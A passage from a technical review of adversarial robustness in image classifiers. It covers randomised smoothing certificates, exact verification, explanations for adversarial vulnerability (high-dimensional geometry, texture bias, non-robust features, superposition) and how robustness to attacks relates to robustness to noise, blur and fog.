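Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first three years shown and by about 9 in the next four. Clean accuracy mostly rose too, which is further evidence that the two conflict less than early results suggested.

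Accuracy under attack is lower on harder data sets. The best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list in April 2026 scored 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack, and Wu and colleagues report 82.45% and 44.07%. On ImageNet, testers usually halve the budget to 4/255. The one ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at that budget in 2020 scored 63.4% on clean images and 27.6% under AutoAttack. Vision transformers later took the top places on the ImageNet leaderboard, several years before they did well on CIFAR-10, probably because ImageNet has far more training images.

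### Proving that no attack will work

AutoAttack can only find failures, so a model that passes may still have some that it missed. A certified defence proves a lower bound on robustness. Randomised smoothing can do this for a network of any size. It takes a classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that f chooses most often.

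Suppose f gives its most common label with probability p_A under this noise, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g's answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

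The proof works because moving the image only moves the centre of the noise, so the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily and f's votes can't change much. A shift of length r lowers the top label's position on the bell curve by at most r/σ and raises the runner-up's by at most the same amount. In the worst case, a shift of r = 0.64, or 1.28 standard deviations, brings both labels to 50%, but any shorter shift leaves the top label ahead.

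We can only estimate p_A from a limited number of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then about 1.23, however stable the classifier really is. A larger radius requires more copies, which take longer to process, or stronger noise, which hides details that f needs to recognise the object.

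The certificate covers only small changes. An L2 change of 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 2.9 brightness steps, well below the usual limit of 8. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph, it alters each by less than half a step. The certificate doesn't cover a small rotation or a sticker if the resulting change exceeds the radius. It also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, since a smoothed classifier can be consistently wrong.

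*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack, which exploits that last gap. It makes changes that are larger than the certified radius but hard for people to notice. These move the image into a region where the classifier gives the wrong label so consistently that the wrong label is certified too. The certificate is mathematically valid, but it would mislead a user who treats it as evidence that the image is genuine.

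### Checking a network exactly

Exact verification either proves that no permitted change to an image alters a particular network's answer or finds a change that does. Most networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers (the unit is "on") and turn negative ones into zero (the unit is "off"). Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and a computer can find its worst case. But there can be too many combinations to check. If 100 units could each be either on or off under the permitted changes, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases.

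A faster method calculates a range for each unit and passes the ranges through the network. Suppose an input a can vary from −1 to 1, and a wrong label's score is ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Each part ranges from 0 to 1, so the method gives the score a maximum of 2. But the true maximum is 1, because a can't be positive and negative at once, so one part is always 0. If the wrong label needed 1.5 to win, the image would be safe but the method couldn't prove it. Splitting the problem into a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 gives the exact answer. Modern verifiers start with ranges and split only where the result is still uncertain.

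Verification works best on networks trained to keep the ranges narrow. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, one such network has a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% and scores 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one point. Verification is much less successful on photographs. A five-layer network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, nearly equal to its 32.64% under AutoAttack, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Exact verifiers have mostly handled networks with up to a few million parameters, often with smaller perturbations. The strongest adversarially trained WideResNets have hundreds of millions of parameters, so their scores under attack remain upper bounds on their true robust accuracy.

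## Why are deep networks so easily disturbed?

No single explanation accounts for all the evidence. The best-supported explanation is that training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint patterns that a small change to the input can reverse. High-dimensional geometry and a preference for texture explain parts of the problem. Interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal numbers represent, has added another possible cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Superposition can make small artificial networks vulnerable, but how much it matters in full-sized ones is unsettled.

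### Is an error always close by?

In a space with many dimensions, even a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with an artificial task in 500 dimensions. The two classes were points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a small network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD but kept it on the same sphere, so that the correct label could not change. It still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

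This happens because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, whichever point we choose as the pole. On an ordinary ball, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches about 11° from the pole. In 500 dimensions it reaches 84°, which brings it close to most other points. A cap is the shape that keeps errors as far away as possible, so for any classifier with error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

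Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ has the same meaning as in randomised smoothing. With 1% error and 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and nearly all came close to the limit as long as their error rates were high enough to measure. For this data set, the only way to become more robust is to make fewer errors on clean data. This doesn't hold for real images, where adversarial training makes networks more robust but usually lowers their clean accuracy. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay 6.59 away on average. The average distance for a real network with 0.7% error was only 1.3, so the geometry would allow a much more robust network with a similar error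 rate. Unlike points on a sphere, digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and errors can lie far out along one of the directions with more variation.

Robustness is possible even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that tells them apart almost perfectly, with or without an attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

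Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to the cube that contains all images with brightness values from 0 to 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half the cube. For a random image from that class, the classifier is either wrong already or becomes wrong after some change of L2 length ε or less, with probability at least

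1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the cube. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 length of 1.74. If the class were spread evenly (U = 1), a change of up to that length would be enough to cause an error on all but about one image in two billion.

Real classes are much more concentrated than that. Suppose every image in a class had just 31 of its 3,072 values in the upper half of the brightness range. U would then be at least 2³¹, or over two billion, and the formula would guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability. Zhao also judges, in a monograph, that geometry alone probably does not explain practical attacks.

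A related idea is that real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Training examples determine a classifier's outputs on that surface but hardly constrain them just off it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that an attacker can leave a low-dimensional surface in many directions when the surrounding space is high-dimensional. This idea may well apply to photographs, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on the spheres never left the surface.

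### Texture instead of shape

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks and people on images whose shape and texture conflicted. People mostly go by shape, but for an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

Noise and blur destroy fine detail, so if networks depend on texture, these corruptions should harm them more than they harm people, and they do. To test whether this dependence was built into the network, Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same design on Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph is repainted in an unrelated artistic style so that texture no longer predicts the label. The network learned to use shape and became more robust. The preference for texture therefore comes largely from the training data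 rather than the convolutional design.

However, this experiment changed two things at once. The network learned to use shape, but it also trained on heavily altered pictures, and varied edits can improve robustness by themselves, as they do in AugMix. The texture account also explains little about faint attacks, since changing each brightness value by 3% does not replace a cat's texture with an elephant's.

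### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks work by changing patterns that really do help to classify clean images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

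E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change within the budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it stops being useful when an attacker can make small changes to the input. Suppose that two measurements distinguish cats from dogs. The class averages differ by 10 on measurement A, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class, and by 0.2 on measurement B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Classifying by A alone gives 16% errors and by B alone 2%, so ordinary training favours B. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the error rate rises to only 17% for A but to 98% for B.

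This account predicts that a network could learn to classify ordinary images from adversarial perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested it as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary images.
2. Take each training image, such as a dog, and pick a new label at random, such as "cat".
3. Alter the image slightly until the network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
4. Store the altered image with the label "cat". Most of the resulting training set looks mislabelled to people.
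5. Train a new network from scratch on this set only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Because the new labels are random, only the perturbations predict them, not what people see in the pictures. The second network still scored 63.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned those quirks and done no better than chance.

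In a harder version, every class had a fixed new label. All dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would then label ordinary dogs "cat" and be wrong almost every time. The table also includes Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
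|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in the same way. An ordinary network trained on the altered images was fairly accurate both with and without an attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the altered images instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

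The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks made against the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

One objection to the experiment is that an image altered to fool a network into answering "cat" might also look very slightly more like a cat, so the second network could be learning from faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. They are less likely to explain the result in the version with fixed labels, where a slight trace of cat would have to outweigh a plainly visible dog.

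Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. A new network also learns nothing useful from them. Some attacks therefore exploit flaws in a particular classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. These features can't be the only cause if untrained networks are vulnerable too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies networks with random weights.

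The definition of a useful, non-robust feature also includes features whose non-robust part predicts nothing. For example, the sum of a robust, useful feature and a useless one that an attacker can easily change can meet the definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which Goh raised, but reply that a network trained on such features would not have learned to classify ordinary images.

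Researchers also disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should help under several different training methods, not only the one that Ilyas and colleagues used. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether the patterns are real properties of objects or artefacts, like lens flare. A flare is good evidence of a nearby bright light, but the lens produces it, so a classifier that used it would do well only until someone changed the lens.

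### How overlapping features let small pushes add up

The experiment with relabelled images does not explain how a network's internal workings turn a faint pattern into a wrong answer. Superposition offers a mechanism. In this research, a feature is something that the network represents, such as "fur" or "wheel", and each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and its direction is vᵢ, of length 1, the layer's output is roughly

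h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M·v_M

To read off feature j, later layers measure how far h extends along vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

The first term is the correct value. The sum is interference from the other features. In it, vᵢ·vⱼ is the overlap between two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles, so if it stores 100 features, some must overlap. The interference is usually small because most features are absent from any one image.

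If 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2, positive or negative. Suppose "wheel" is absent and two other features are present at strength 0.5. They change the "wheel" reading by about 0.2 at most, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small. But if an attacker pushes each of the 99 other features by just 0.05, choosing the sign of each push to match that feature's overlap with "wheel", each push adds about 0.01 to the reading. Together they add about 1, as if a wheel were fully present. With random signs, the total would typically be about 0.1, and if all the directions were at right angles, it would be zero.

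The arithmetic is the same as for a linear classifier under FGSM, but inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that an attacker can repeat the process at each layer, so that false readings in one layer help cause larger ones in the next. They argue that this also explains why perturbations look like noise, since the many features an attacker pushes may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

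### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the input, and b can suppress small amounts of interference. The network stores more features when they are rarer in the data, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with changes to the input of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from an unexplained dip when the network stored pairs of features in opposite directions.

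Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attack better than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The true features of a full-sized network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximately rebuilds a layer's output from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that had been trained against attacks of different strengths. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as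 a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other change that would cause it. Another possible explanation is that a robust network filters out faint patterns, so its outputs contain less detail to rebuild, whether or not its features overlap less.

Attacked images also activated more dictionary features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. FGSM raised it only to 128 but also causes many errors on ImageNet, so an attack can succeed without a large increase in active features.

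### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. Because the labelling rule is exact, they could recompute the correct label after every change to the input, and they counted an attack only if it fooled the network without changing that label.

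For a network of this kind, the change that best moves the answer from class j to class k is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e turns the input into the layer's output, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the changes that PGD found. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units. Random changes scored zero.

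This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. PGD follows a gradient, so it would end up close to this direction with or without superposition.

Varying the amount of superposition is a better test. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two units, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. In networks with five units, accuracy under attack also fell steadily as the number of classes rose.

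Stevinson and colleagues also varied which features tended to appear together. When features appeared independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When features appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When each feature tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed ring, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. An attack depends on how features overlap, so it should work on any network where they overlap in the same way.

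They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and attacked them with a budget of 2/255. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The last column of the table shows, as a correlation, how well the overlaps between classes predicted such side effects.

| Units in the narrow layer (10 classes) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation |
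|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

Overlap in this layer clearly affects the form of an attack but seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. Widening the layer from two units to fit all ten classes left the network almost as vulnerable, although the same change had eliminated successful attacks in the toy task. Features may still overlap in the transformer's earlier layers, or the attacks may exploit some other weakness. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and note that an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

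### When robust networks use more features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it often does the opposite. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how a layer divides its activity among the features in the dictionary. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

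F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that features must share units. On toy networks, where the true amount of superposition was known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

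Adversarial training increased the effective number of features up to twofold in networks that distinguished two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late layers. The increase in late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width. Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that defend against attack, while one short of capacity drops some. They do not explain several results, including cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

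These findings may not contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, because the two groups measured different things. Gorton and Lewis measured how well a fixed number of features can rebuild the response to one image, whereas Bereska and colleagues measured how many features a layer uses across all images. If adversarial training made a layer use 200 features instead of 100, but only 10 per image instead of 20, an autoencoder limited to 16 features per image would rebuild the responses better, which suggests less superposition. But the effective number of features would double, which suggests more. The two groups also studied different networks. A ResNet18 that has to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes may be short of capacity, in which case Bereska and colleagues would also expect it to lose features.

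Neither measure captures the overlaps, although the formula for interference depends on them. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. The first two directions are at right angles. If the third lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the inputs for class 3. If the third is turned by 90°, the same attack changes those inputs strongly. Both networks store three features in two dimensions, so counting features does not distinguish them.

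To settle the question, researchers would have to change superposition directly in a full-sized network, keep its data and clean accuracy the same, and measure its accuracy under a strong attack. Bereska and colleagues suggest building networks whose design limits superposition. If reducing the overlap in every layer made such a network much more accurate under attack, superposition would be a major cause. If that accuracy barely changed, as when Stevinson and colleagues widened a single layer, other causes would have to matter more. An easier first step would be to apply both autoencoder measures to the same pairs of ordinary and robust networks.

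In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide only indirect evidence and do not test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack. Despite the title, they trained on images with Gaussian blur or noise, not on attacked images. Fine-tuning on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and the network settled on the correct label in an earlier layer. Yet autoencoder features for a clean image and its blurred copy were about as similar after fine-tuning as before. A network can therefore become more robust to a corruption without an obvious change in its features.

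### Why are robust networks easier to interpret?

Adversarially trained networks are often easier for people to interpret. Their units are more likely to respond to recognisable concepts, and their input gradients tend to highlight meaningful parts of the image instead of scattered pixels. Conversely, Bereska and colleagues cite several interpretability techniques that also made networks more robust.

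Ilyas and colleagues attribute the clearer gradients to the removal of non-robust features. In the example with two measurements, the best linear classifier weights each measurement by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance, which gives 0.4 for A and 80 for B. Its gradient points almost entirely along B, although nearly all the visible difference between cats and dogs is in A. Adversarial training acts like adding variance to both measurements. If it adds 1 to each variance, the weights become 0.38 and 0.20, and the gradient points mainly along A.

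Gorton and Lewis offer a different explanation, that a unit is easier to interpret when fewer features share it. That would fit networks that lose features under adversarial training, but not those that gain them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the added features may be richer and closer to human concepts than the shortcuts they replace, or that only networks that lose features become easier to interpret. They did not measure interpretability, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

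If an ordinary network's decision depends on non-robust features that people can't see, a tool that explains the decision by showing only recognisable parts of the image leaves out some of what determined it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the network itself has to be trained to use features that people can recognise, because making the explanation clearer is not enough.

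## Does robustness to one disturbance bring robustness to the others?

Robustness to one disturbance carries over only partly to others. On small images, networks trained to resist attack are also more robust to noise and blur, but less robust to fog. Training on noise gives slight protection against very weak attacks. More limited evidence suggests that adversarial training makes little difference to robustness to missing data.

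### One linear model under all three disturbances

The linear classifier used earlier to explain FGSM allows a direct comparison of the disturbances. It has one weight for each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph, and every weight has size 0.01 and a random sign. The inputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Disturbance | Change in the score | Calculation |
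|---|---|---|
| Every value moves up or down by 1/255 at random | 0.015 (one standard deviation) | 0.01 × √150,528 / 255 |
| Half the values are missing and replaced by their mean | 0.69 (one standard deviation) | 0.01 × 0.25 × √75,264 |
| An attacker moves every value by 1/255 | 5.9 | 0.01 × 150,528 / 255 |

Unlike an attacker's changes, random changes partly cancel out. Losing half the image has about 45 times the effect of faint random noise, and an invisible attack has almost nine times the effect of losing half the image.

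Random noise and randomly missing values move the score in proportion to √Σwᵢ², while the attack moves it in proportion to Σ|wᵢ|. If the model put all its weight on 1% of the inputs, with weights of 0.1, the sum of squares would stay the same, so noise and randomly missing values would do as much harm as before. But the attack would move the score by only 0.59, making the model ten times more robust to it. However, if a hole in the image covered those inputs, the model would lose all the information it uses.

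These assumptions leave out a lot, most importantly the correlation between neighbouring pixels in a photograph. A model can often guess a single missing pixel from those around it, but not a whole missing region. Fog changes neighbouring pixels together, so its effects need not cancel. Also, trained weights do not have random signs, and deep networks are not linear.

### From random noise to the worst case

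Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root relationship also holds for some nonlinear classifiers. Let r be the L2 length of the smallest change that gives an image a different label. That change goes straight to the boundary between two labels. A random step in d dimensions is mostly parallel to the boundary, with only about 1/√d of its length directed towards it, so random noise typically has to reach a length of about √d·r to change the label. For the photograph above, √d is 388.

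They also considered an attacker limited to m randomly chosen directions and their combinations. The smallest successful change then has a length of about √(d/m)·r. If m is 1% of d, this is only about ten times the unrestricted minimum r, and the change may still be too small to see.

The proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat. For random noise, a ball of radius greater than 5d times r must fit against the boundary on either side without crossing it. This condition is strict, but Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were accurate for several deep networks.

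The result is good news about noise, because an image can lie very close to a boundary and still keep its label under heavy noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue in the other direction. If noise with standard deviation σ causes a linear model to make errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

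r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function used in randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, r is 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An error in one noisy copy out of a hundred therefore implies an adversarial example 24 times closer than the noisy copies are.

To see whether real networks behave like this, they found the noise level at which each test image was misclassified 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images were close to the linear prediction, so adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from how often these networks fail in noise. An adversarially trained network departed furthest from the prediction. Its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise implied.

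Ford and colleagues add a bound that requires no assumption about the network. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all noisy copies of an image lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate in noise. To raise that distance to 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the error rate would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million. The bound applies only to images that already contain noise. For clean images, the argument still depends on the network being close to linear.

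An MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues resisted small attacks but did no better in noise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined a network trained in the same way and found that its first layer ignored pixel values below a threshold equal to the attack budget. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so changes to them within that budget have no effect. Strong noise can exceed the threshold, which would explain why the network's resistance to attacks did not extend to noise.

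Testing a defence on noisy images can also reveal that it is weak. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had relied on masked gradients, including JPEG compression, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This test takes little compute, but a defence can pass a similar one and still fail against attacks. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar scores to a clean image and its attacked copy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it cut the rate at which predicted labels changed between frames by 41% on a small-image version of ImageNet-P, even though attackers had already bypassed it.

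### Does training against attack help with corruption?

The answer differs between data sets. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using CIFAR-10 figures from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) and ImageNet figures for ResNet-50 from Rusak and colleagues.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
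|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 60.5% |
| All corruptions, average | 77.3% | 81.0% | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 27.0% | 19.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 45.8% | 5.8% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 39.1% | 7.8% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on glass blur and pixelation on both data sets but reduced it on fog and contrast. Results for noise were conflicting. With adversarial training, a larger ImageNet network, ResNet-152, lost almost no accuracy on noise, but its accuracy on fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%.

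The result also depends on how robustness is scored. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images, yet mCE, with the ordinary network as the baseline, worsened from 100 to 108. This measure divides the network's error rate on each corruption by the baseline's, so it gives the most weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. For example, adversarial training raised the error rate under brightness changes from 5% to 13%, which more than doubled the score for that corruption. On ImageNet, much of the loss in accuracy on corrupted images came from lower clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 48% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, not far below the ordinary network's 52%.

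Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, scored networks by this kind of ratio. They trained ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet animals into five groups and tested ten disturbances, including rotation and squares that covered part of the picture. The ratio averaged 0.85 for both the ordinary network and one trained on PGD attacks. They concluded that robustness to attacks and robustness to common disturbances are independent, but large gains and losses cancelled out in the average. PGD training raised the ratio from 0.81 to 0.95 for noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, and lowered it from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 for shifted images. For the covering squares it barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.94.

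Training on corruptions does little to protect a network against adversarial attack. Rusak and colleagues attacked networks with an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Under this attack, accuracy was 18.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 28.1% after training on Gaussian noise and 58.5% after adversarial training. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on all ten of their disturbances and found no gain against white-box attacks, but their attack budgets were 5 to 50 times larger than Rusak's. Noise training may slightly increase the perturbation needed to cause an error, though not enough to stop an attack of the usual size.

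Robustness to a single corruption can also disappear when a second is added. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 on Gaussian noise, and it then correctly classified 57% of ImageNet photographs with the benchmark's strongest noise. On the published copies of the noisy images, which are compressed as JPEGs, accuracy fell to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference. Results on freshly corrupted images are therefore not directly comparable with results on the published files.

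### Fine detail and broad patterns

Yin and colleagues explain many of these gains and losses by frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, as between sky and ground, while high frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Noise contains much more high-frequency change than natural photographs do, and blur mostly removes fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

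Ordinary networks use fine detail that people can hardly see. A network trained and tested on ImageNet photographs with the low frequencies filtered out still reached about 50% accuracy, although the pictures looked almost blank. Adversarial training and noise training both teach a network to ignore such detail and rely on broader patterns, which fog disturbs.

The linear model gives a rough idea of why this could happen. If fog brightens every value by 0.1, the effects mostly cancel when the weights have random signs, and the score moves by about 0.39. If the weights keep the same sign throughout each 16 × 16 patch, it moves by about 10.8. Independent pixel noise moves both scores equally. But neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are similar, so the model with same-sign patches also gets a stronger signal from the picture, and the same noise is smaller relative to that signal.

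To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of training made networks much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. Under noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either other network.

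Frequency does not fully explain whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to another. Training a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog lowered its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%. One proposed explanation is that a network can learn to ignore fine detail, but not low frequencies, because these carry most of the content of a photograph.

Attacks can also use low frequencies. Perturbations against the adversarially trained network were concentrated there, much like natural images. Removing fine detail, as JPEG compression does, should therefore not be expected to stop an attacker. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its data set, training method and design. Penalising some of these sensitivities in training improved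 accuracy in robustness tests.

Training on more varied images avoided most of the trade-off. AutoAugment, a mixture of image edits tuned only for accuracy on clean images, raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 86%. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even after Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits that overlap with the test corruptions.

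### Does training with missing parts help?

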